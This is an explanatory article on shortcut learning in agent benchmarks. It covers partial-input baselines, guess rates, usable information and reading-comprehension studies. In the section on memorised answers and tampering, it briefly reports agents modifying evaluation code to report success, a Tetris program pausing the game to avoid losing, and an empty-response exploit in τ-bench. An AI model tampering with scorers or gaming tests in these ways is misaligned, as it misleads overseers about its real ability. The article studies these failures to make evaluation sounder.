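# Shortcut learning in agent benchmarks and the removal of information from instructions

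## Shortcuts, agent benchmarks and the information an instruction gives away

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks on which researchers compare AI agents, which are models that act over several steps in an environment by moving, using tools or talking. Designers usually build a benchmark around a particular ability, called its intended capability, such as seeing, remembering or asking the right question. They treat a high score as evidence that the agent has this ability. This inference fails when an agent can succeed without the ability, often because the wording of the task already contains what the agent was supposed to find out. Researchers call this problem shortcut learning, and one remedy is to remove information from the instruction.

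A task in an agent benchmark has three or four parts. The instruction is the text the agent receives at the start. The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change, such as a simulated kitchen, a website or a software project. Some benchmarks add a dialogue, in which a second model (a simulated user) plays the person giving the task and answers the agent's questions. The scorer is the program or judging model that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

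The scorer checks the result against the full requirement, meaning everything the finished work must satisfy, including anything the agent hasn't been told. An instruction can state all or only part of the full requirement.

### Shortcut learning

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from work on image and text models that predates current agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Its plainest example is a network that labels cows correctly in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass was enough to label them. An ordinary test does not expose this because its photographs come from the same pool as the training photographs and also mostly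 show cows on grass.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so its performance fell to chance when the shapes switched places. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape is the right rule only because the experimenter intended it, and nothing in the data shows that intention.

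For agents, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more broadly, as any way of succeeding on a benchmark without using the intended capability. The agent may learn the shortcut in training or find it during the run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that designers should make a task solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. A shortcut violates the "only if" part of this condition. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary searching, caching or file access can comply with every rule and still invalidate the measurement.

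### The toast example

In an invented example, someone tells a household robot, "Put the toast on the blue plate in the dining room." The benchmark's designers want to test whether the robot can see which plate the speaker means. Of the three plates in the room, the blue one is at the only laid place on the table, and the white and green ones are on the sideboard. A person walking in would know where to put the toast without being told the colour. The task requires only that the toast end up on the blue plate, and the scorer checks exactly that.

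The robot could read the colour in the instruction. It could learn the colour from later dialogue, if the speaker mentions the plate again or answers a question about it. It could infer the colour from the laid place in the scene, as the designers intend. Or it could rely only on a habit from training. If toast went on a blue plate in nearly every training episode, the robot may head for a blue plate whatever the room looks like.

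When the instruction includes the word "blue", the test no longer measures whether the robot understands the scene. The robot can succeed by matching the word to a blue patch and ignoring the knife, the cup and the table. Success shows only that it can recognise a colour, and a robot that doesn't understand the scene will get the same score as one that does.

Real instructions give away much more than a colour. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, the agent must repair a real software project from a bug report. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a manual screening in 2024 found that for 32.67% of successful repairs, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments.

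Deleting the word leaves "Put the toast on the plate in the dining room." This may not be enough, because the agent may still recover the removed information from an unintended cue, called a leak. For example, the simulated user may answer the robot's first question with "the blue one", or the designers may have placed the correct plate nearest the door in every room. Editing the text also doesn't remove the habit the robot learned in training. Even in a test without leaks, a robot that picks a plate at random will sometimes be right, so the score must be adjusted for chance before it means much. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool developed by Amazon that had learned to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names would not have helped, since the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

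Benchmark designers can easily let a scene reveal the task by accident. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) examines LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In LIBERO-Goal, ten goals share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target object comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout predicts the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where things start, which makes the instruction redundant. Deleting words from such an instruction removes almost nothing the agent needs. Success on LIBERO-Spatial was still 61 to 64% with unreadable instructions.

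In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. They then kept the scene fixed and requested a different object. Three models went to the location from the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, which they call an instruction shortcut.

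Of these shortcuts, the instruction shortcut is harder to fix by deleting words from a benchmark. In the invented kitchen, the word "toast" alone might be enough to send the arm to the blue plate's usual place, even with the colour removed from the text. Zhang and colleagues traced the effect inside π0.5 by blocking connections. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route by which the instruction directs attention within the image reduced that number to 0, and blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64. So the model could partly locate the object by sight, but a remembered location often overrode what it saw. The fault doesn't show while objects stay in their training positions, because the seen and remembered locations are the same.

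### Memorised answers, tampering and vagueness

People often group shortcuts with other problems that make a score misleading. A grading rubric in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, has a single flag for credit from leakage, evaluation tampering, memorisation or "degenerate shortcuts". A single flag is convenient for catching suspicious runs, but the problems it covers need different remedies, and editing the instruction fixes only some of them.

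Researchers call it contamination when a model has seen test answers in training. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human experts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number. In the kitchen example, contamination would mean that the robot had been trained in this same room, with its correct plate. This differs from a habit carried over from similar tasks, because a memorised answer belongs to one test item.

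Memorisation and shortcut learning overlap, since a recalled answer also bypasses the intended capability, and the record of a run may not show which occurred. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), researchers removed tools that the tasks required, and agents sometimes produced correct outputs anyway. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had given its final answer without calling any required tool. The paper suggests memorisation as one possible explanation, but answers that were easy to guess would produce the same pattern.

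Tampering with the scorer is different from taking a shortcut. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents modified the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they had done. In the kitchen example, the toast would still be in the toaster while the record showed a pass. An agent that takes a shortcut does put the toast on the right plate, but its success doesn't show that it has the ability being tested. Auditing recorded runs is the way to detect tampering.

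The border is not sharp here either. Geirhos and colleagues count exploiting a badly designed reward as a form of shortcut, and mention a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the scorer accepts an empty response to them as correct. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks without interfering with anything or using any knowledge of airline tickets.

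A merely vague instruction causes the opposite problem, because it makes capable agents fail. Anthropic describes a fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task can ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. Even a capable agent could not know where to put it. The toast instruction would be vague in this way if the designers deleted "blue" and also cleared the table, leaving three plates in a row. If the robot then failed, the failure would not be evidence about its sight. Designers who remove information from an instruction have to leave it recoverable somewhere else.

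*VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed helpful details such as colours, sources and intermediate steps from household instructions, but tried to keep the task the same. It kept a pair of instructions only if three annotators independently agreed that both described the same task and that the shorter one was unambiguous. Over 1,303 pairs, the success rate of six agents fell by an average of 19.65% relative to the original instructions. On a real robot arm, success fell from 50% to 10% over ten trials when "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table". The models were old, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence about current agents. The earphone example may also not meet the benchmark's own standard, since the shorter instruction omits how many earphones there are and where they are.

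Contamination can help a model complete a vaguely specified task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task contained details from the software's release notes, including that parameter. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed because they remembered information missing from the instructions.

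Giving too much away in an instruction and saying too little are closely connected problems, as a recent overhaul of a programming benchmark shows. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed 731 tasks and classed 22 as giving away details of the solution or the tests, and 141 as testing something the instruction never stated. One leaky instruction directed the agent to a particular error-handling block in a particular function, and the repaired version states only which error the application must produce. The engineers' rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original fix achieved it. No wording could satisfy this rule when a test depended on an incidental detail of the original fix, because omitting the detail made the task unfair and including it gave the solution away. The engineers discarded those tasks. Leaks were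 also hard to recognise by reading. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged for leaking the solution.

### The designer's responsibility

The argument that benchmark designers are responsible for preventing shortcuts dates from July 2024, when *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) criticised the agent benchmarks of the time. The paper noted that these benchmarks were small, typically a few hundred tasks, and that a developer could program knowledge of the tasks directly into an agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of them.

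Kapoor and colleagues' main case was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent, STeP, was 35.8% accurate, more than double the accuracy of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added a set ending to the web address, a method that would stop working as soon as the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues did not blame the developers, who had wanted to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, but reading the leaderboard as a measure of general skill on the web would be a mistake.

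They proposed held-out tests, tasks that developers never see, and argued that those tasks should differ more from the public ones when the claimed ability is broader. Of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed, 5 had a suitable held-out set or at least a declared plan for one, and 7 had no held-out set of any kind and no sign that one was coming. They argued that benchmark designers should be the ones to prevent shortcuts, because it is much easier to design a benchmark that blocks them than to check every agent for them.

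Held-out tasks work well against lookup tables and fixed procedures, and should expose many habits, but they don't help when the instruction contains the answer. If the held-out room has a green plate and the new instruction includes the word "green", the robot can still match colours, so the designer also has to change the text.

The practical argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024. When Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks a year later, seven had flaws that made success on a task an unreliable sign of whether an agent had the ability being tested. Kirgis and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *AI Agents That Matter*, now argue that better design cannot anticipate every exploit and that evaluators must also examine the records of what agents did.

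## What removing an input can and cannot prove

To adjust the toast robot's score for chance, the designers need to know how often a good guesser would succeed with the information left after the word "blue" is removed. They also need to know what a removal test can establish. Much of the evidence on that question comes from studies of text classifiers done before current agents existed.

### The guess rate

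Let x stand for the information the agent still has and y for the correct answer. For any particular x, the best guess is the answer that most often goes with it, and that guess is right with probability max P(y | x). The guess rate is the average of this probability over all values of x:

G(X) = Σ P(x) × max P(y | x)

The sum runs over every value of x, and the maximum over every possible answer y. With no information, the best strategy is to always give the most common answer, which succeeds with probability max P(y). Computer security uses the same quantity. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) considers an attacker who has one try at guessing a secret. The difference between the attacker's chances before and after seeing the system's output is called additive leakage.

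Suppose the designers of the toast task build 100 episodes with four plate colours, 50 in the dining room and 50 in the kitchen.

| Room | Blue | White | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Both rooms | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Each colour is correct in 25 episodes, so a robot with no information has a guess rate of 25%. Deleting the colour word still leaves the name of the room in the instruction. In the dining room, the best guess is blue, which is correct in 20 of 50 episodes, or 40%. In the kitchen, the best guess is any colour except blue, each of which is correct in 15 of 50 episodes, or 30%. The two rooms occur equally often, so the guess rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%. The room name raises the guess rate by 10 percentage points, but a designer who checked only the bottom row would miss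 this because the colours are balanced there.

A robot that scores 35% has therefore given no sign of understanding the scene. One that scores 60% must be getting information from somewhere other than the room name, but we can't tell from the score whether it recognised the laid place or always went to the plate nearest the door. With only a hundred episodes, a robot with a true success rate of 35% would usually score between about 26% and 44%.

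Counting works here because there are only two rooms, but whole sentences rarely repeat. If every instruction in a benchmark is unique, each one occurs with only one answer, and the formula gives a meaningless guess rate of 100%. Researchers instead train a model on one set of partial inputs and test it on another, which is called a partial-input baseline. Apart from sampling luck, the model's accuracy can't exceed the true guess rate, but it can be much lower.

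### Hypothesis-only baselines

Two papers from 2018 did much to establish this check, both on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

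Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed the premise and trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. This should make the task impossible, since nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from another sentence they haven't read. The classifier still scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

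*Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) points out that a high score does not identify the cue. To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues also counted words. "Nobody" and "sleeping" signaled contradiction, the latter probably because a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. "Outdoors" signaled entailment. The workers' guidelines may have encouraged this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis.

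Deleting the easy examples may not eliminate shortcuts. If designers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such cues across the labels instead.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.00% against 34.28%. On one dataset it scored 86.57%, while the best published result from a model given both sentences was 80.6%. Many hypotheses in that dataset state that someone or something in an event was sentient, aware or moving. The network could label such hypotheses correctly without the other sentence, for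 example because experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from relying on a word like "nobody", because it reflects real knowledge of the world.

Kaushik and Lipton soon applied the approach to reading comprehension, and other researchers applied it to navigation by testing agents without vision or without language. The weakness persisted when language models replaced the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86 to 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had written "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The three models are old, but anyone who uses a model to write thousands of task instructions has reason to run the same check.

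A high score is harder to interpret when the model is stronger, because stronger models can sometimes work out what is missing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. The models also often tried to infer the question, and the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases when the answer was correct, against 9% when it was incorrect. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is only soft evidence of how a model reached its answer.

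*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty multiple-choice questions, builds on this result. It flags a shortcut only when models answer correctly without seeing the question and the question they infer differs from the original. This rule is sensible for a test of knowledge or reasoning, but it would be wrong for a benchmark meant to test whether an agent looks for missing information or asks for it, because an agent can infer the information correctly without doing either.

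### What a low score leaves open

A partial-input baseline can fail even when the partial input contains the answer, because the model is too weak to use it. One of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets turns sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" into hypotheses that replace "they" with "dogs" or "people". A human reader could often judge these without the premise, since the hypothesis repeats everything except the pronoun. Yet the hypothesis-only network scored 49.95%, which is chance, and the best model published at the time scored 49.5% with both sentences.

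*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on only the answer options reached 93% on the multiple-choice benchmark GoldenSwag and 87% on the older HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options, without that training, are less accurate on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which makes GoldenSwag look like the sounder test.

Low scores can have causes other than a clean dataset, though designers still take them as evidence of one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of inference about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21 to 29% when models see only the hypothesis and not the premise. Random guessing would be expected to score 33.3%, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But these are F1 scores, which fall when a model neglects any label. If they average over three equally common labels, a model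 that always answered "neutral" because it had no premise would score about 17%. The low scores may therefore show only that the models defaulted to one label.

Even an ideal partial-input model would miss a pattern that spans two parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). Each pair of code words stands for a label:

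| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so a model given only an A from the premise still has three equally likely labels to choose from, as does a model given only a B from the hypothesis. If the dataset consists only of these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines score 33.3%, while a model given both code words can reach 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

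An agent benchmark could have the same flaw if, for example, the correct plate depended on a combination of the instruction's wording and the camera angle. An agent given only the text or only the images would score at chance, while an agent trained on both could learn the pattern.

Real data contain weaker patterns of this type. Feng and colleagues trained a model on SNLI hypotheses plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.10% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.28% for a model given both full sentences. In one example, adding the word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In the training captions, children who look at cameras tend to smile.

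### Whether a model uses the cue

A high score after part of the input is removed shows that a model could succeed without that part, but a model that receives everything may still use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating must cheat without the relevant context, but may learn to do the task properly when everything is available.

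To test this, they trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on full SNLI pairs, where it reached 91% accuracy, and another on hypotheses alone, where it reached 70%. They then chose test examples that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a green field, so the hypothesis is false. The edited premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

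They made 300 such edits to SNLI pairs, 50 for each of the six possible label changes. The full model got 90% right when a contradiction became an entailment and 76 to 78% for four other changes, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. They also made 300 edits in a related task, where an added sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely, and the model got about 75% of those right.

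The model was clearly using the premise, but its accuracy across the edited SNLI pairs averages about 73%, well below its usual 91%. Either the cues in the hypotheses still influenced its answers or the edited pairs were harder. The "but they don't" in the title is too strong for these figures. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full models *might* be ignoring the context.

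Editing by hand limits such studies to a few hundred examples. An easier method would be to blank out the premise for a model trained on full inputs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject this in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, because a model that has never encountered a blank premise may behave strangely for that reason alone. Similarly, a trained robot given an unusually short instruction may behave strangely only because such instructions are unfamiliar.

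Their alternative, the counterfactual attentiveness test, replaces the premise with one from another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should get the label "neutral", so the test uses only examples that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction. If the model changes its answer after the replacement, it is attending to the premise. The test measures how often this happens, averaged over five random replacements per example.

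The results depended heavily on the dataset:

- On RTE, a small inference dataset, trained models changed their answers 97 to 100% of the time.
- On MultiNLI, where hypothesis-only models did far better than chance, the rate was between 46.9% and 81.8%.
- On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model trained without the proper passages scored up to 98.5%. Models trained on full inputs nevertheless changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when the passage changed.

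MultiNLI and SQuAD2.0 both contain strong cues, but only the MultiNLI models showed much sign of relying on them. Accuracy did not predict attentiveness either. When GPT-3's prompt included nine worked examples instead of none, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Training T5-large on randomly mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

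The test works only if a random swap changes the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps per dataset by hand, and this held for 92 to 100% of them on every dataset except SNLI. They dropped SNLI because the new label was right only 70% of the time. So many of its captions describe a man or a woman that two random sentences often seem to contradict each other. A model that only checked whether the two sentences shared words would also score almost perfectly, so a high attentiveness score shows that the premise affects the model's answer, but not that the model reasons about the premise.

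### Usable information

The guess rate assumes a guesser who can exploit every pattern, which no real agent can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted enemy messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

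Their measure therefore depends on a chosen class of models, V. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its error is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one, measured in bits. H(Y) is the lowest average error that any model in the class can achieve without the input, and H(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

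If the class contains every possible model, this equals the ordinary mutual information. In the toast example, identifying one of four equally likely colours takes 2 bits. Knowing the room reduces this to about 1.91, so the room name supplies about 0.09 bits. This measure can detect a cue that the guess rate misses. If blue were correct in 40 of 50 dining-room episodes and 30 of 50 kitchen episodes, the best guess would be blue in both rooms, and the guess rate would be 70% with or without the room name. The room would still change the probability of blue, which could matter in combination with another cue.

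In standard information theory, processing a message can never add information about the answer. It can increase usable information, as when decrypting a message lets someone use contents they couldn't use before. Because usable information depends on the reader, a removal can work against one class of agents and fail against another. If a designer replaces "blue" with "the colour of a clear sky", a program that matches colour words loses the cue, but a language model does not. Similarly, with Feng and colleagues' code words, a classifier that only adds up a separate score for each word cannot get all nine pairs right, even with both sentences.

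*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) turned the theory into a practical test that requires training only two models. One learns from the real inputs and the other from blank inputs, and the difference in their average error on new examples estimates the usable information. With the language model BERT on SNLI, the full pairs supplied between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, depending on the label. Hypotheses alone supplied 0.55 to 0.59 bits, nearly half as much, and premises alone supplied almost none. Shuffling all the words left 0.98 to 1.22 bits, so BERT relied very little on word order.

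A conditional version of the measure counts only what an input adds to information the model already has. In a hate-speech dataset, a list of 50 potentially offensive words supplied 0.490 bits about the label. Given the sentiment of the text, the words still added 0.482 bits, so they were not just a proxy for negative sentiment. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses such measures as unit tests for datasets. The toast designers could use the conditional version to measure how much the rest of the instruction reveals about the plate once the room is known.

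### How to read a removal test

In the table, "chance" means the guess rate with no information.

| Removal | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test a model on one part of the input | Well above chance | That part helps predict the answer, and a model with the full input might rely on it. |
| Train and test a model on one part of the input | Near chance | This kind of model found no usable pattern in that part. A stronger model might find one. |
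| Train and test a separate model on each part | All near chance | No single part gives the answer away to these models, but a combination still could. |
| Blank out a part for a model trained on full inputs | Score holds | The model can succeed on these examples without that part. |
| Blank out a part for a model trained on full inputs | Score falls | The model needed that part, or the unfamiliar input disrupted it. |
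| Swap in a part from another example | Answer stays the same | The model ignored that part here, provided the swap changed the correct answer. |
| Swap in a part from another example | Answer changes | That part affects the answer, perhaps only through a crude cue such as shared words. |
| Edit a part so that the correct answer changes | Answer follows the edit | The model uses that part and can override cues elsewhere in the input. |
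| Edit a part so that the correct answer changes | Old answer remains | A cue elsewhere may outweigh the edited part, or the model misread the edit. |
| Delete a fact from an agent's instruction | Success no higher than the guess rate from the known remaining cues | The score is no evidence that the agent recovered the fact. |
| Delete a fact from an agent's instruction | Success clearly above that guess rate | The agent has another source of information, which may be the intended one or a leak. |

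## Reading-comprehension tests answered with part of the text missing

A reading-comprehension test gives a model a passage and a question about it. Designers take correct answers as evidence that the model read the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this assumption on five popular datasets by removing either the question or the passage.

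### Five datasets with half the input scrambled

The datasets differed a good deal in how their designers had made them:

- bAbI has 20 kinds of short artificial story, generated from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words.
- The Children's Book Test gives 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book. The question is the next sentence with one word missing, and the model chooses from ten words.
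- CNN pairs a news article with a sentence from its summary, from which a name is missing.
- Who-did-What takes the first sentence of a news article and removes a person's name. The passage is a different article about the same events.
- SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model answers by selecting a phrase from the paragraph.

Kaushik and Lipton removed the question by pairing each passage and its answer with a random question. They removed the passage by randomising it. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words. They used three kinds of neural network that were strong at the time but are now obsolete. The table shows some of the results. The figures are percentages correct, except those for SQuAD, which are F1 scores and give partial credit for overlapping words.

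| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 3 | Memory network | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 18 | Memory network | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
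| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What, strict version | Gated-attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, the model exceeded 50% accuracy with the passage alone. On the Children's Book Test, it filled in missing verbs slightly better without the story than with it, which is plausible because the rest of a sentence often determines its verb. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (2016) had already left out the verb and preposition questions because simple language models matched people on them.

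The two rows for names show how much these comparisons depend on the model. Adding the stories raised the memory network's score by only 6 percentage points, but the same stories raised the gated-attention reader's score by 24. A small gap between the question-only score and the full score can therefore mean either that the passage is unnecessary or that the model used it poorly.

Kaushik and Lipton also tried removing most of the passage. A memory network that saw only the last of the 20 sentences did as well on names as one that saw all 20 (22.8% against 22.6%) and better on prepositions, but scored 7 points lower on common nouns. They recommended that anyone who publishes a dataset report question-only and passage-only scores. They suspected that authors had an incentive to leave out unflattering baselines, because doing so may improve a paper's chance of acceptance.

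### Why CNN held up better

Models lost far more accuracy on CNN than on the other fill-in-the-blank datasets when either the question or the passage was missing. Kaushik and Lipton suggested that this was because CNN's designers had removed the names from the text. The designers, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, had worried in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) about questions such as "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", which a model can complete with "cancer" without reading the article.

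To make models read the article, an early test used software to replace each mention of a named person, place or thing with a marker such as "ent212". The markers were shuffled every time a model loaded an example, so that the model could not learn that a particular marker was usually right. A question about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says". Someone who had followed the news could answer the original from memory but would need the article for the altered version.

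Who-did-What offers some support for the explanation. Like CNN, it asks for missing names in news stories, but it leaves the other names in place. There, the passage-only model came within 15 points of the full model, while the gap on CNN was almost 40 points. More recent evidence comes from *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which replaced the names in a model's training text. Without any passage, the ordinary version of a 3-billion-parameter model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions, while the version trained without names answered 1.9%. Names clearly help a model store and recall facts, although this experiment replaced them in the training text, not in the test.

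However, the number of possible answers could account for much of the gap. A CNN article contains about 26 candidates on average, and a Who-did-What question has 3.5, so picking at random would succeed about 4% of the time on CNN and 29% on Who-did-What. The question-only model beat random guessing by more on CNN (about 22 points) than on the strict version of Who-did-What (about 13). Replacing names also leaves some cues untouched. The entity that an article mentions most often is the correct answer to 30.5% of CNN questions, not far below the passage-only model's 38.3%. Kaushik and Lipton did not report training the same models on CNN with its names restored, which would have been a direct test.

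A test can require the passage without requiring close reading. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) scored 67.9% on CNN with a simple classifier. Its most useful feature was whether the words beside the blank also appeared beside a candidate answer in the article. They concluded that the systems of the time were mostly matching single sentences. They also found that replacing names with markers had damaged the test. The software that did this sometimes confused one person with another, and some questions became impossible even for people. They thought such problems put the last 20% of the questions largely out of reach.

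Missing names also affect current models' answers. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question in which a placeholder had replaced "Europe". The model answered with a placeholder it had made up instead of a country. In another case, the replacement eliminated all but one of the answer options, and a model that had previously answered incorrectly chose the correct one.

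### Keeping only the most similar sentence

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, searched 12 datasets for questions that a model could answer by matching words. For each question, they found the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with it, ignoring word endings and common words such as "the", and checked whether that sentence contained the answer.

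On SQuAD, the selected sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions, although the paragraphs average about five sentences. For those questions, the model scored an F1 of 80.6 with the whole paragraph and 82.8 with only that sentence, so the rest of the paragraph slightly hindered it. When the answer was in a different sentence, the score was 66.4.

Researchers also cut the questions short. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the e-mail system of Sony Pictures. Given only the word "When", the model still answered "November 2014", because the passage contained no other date. Across SQuAD, using only the first four words of each question gave an F1 score of 44.6, compared with 77.2 for the full question.

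These results reveal a weakness in SQuAD, which had looked like the soundest of Kaushik and Lipton's five datasets. Their model did poorly with only the question or only the passage, so it needed both. But a few words of the question, or one sentence of the passage, were often enough in place of the full text. Removing an entire input can't reveal this, because it also removes the small piece that the shortcut relies on. The equivalent test for an agent benchmark would be to cut the instruction to its first few words, or to keep only the part of the scene that the instruction mentions.

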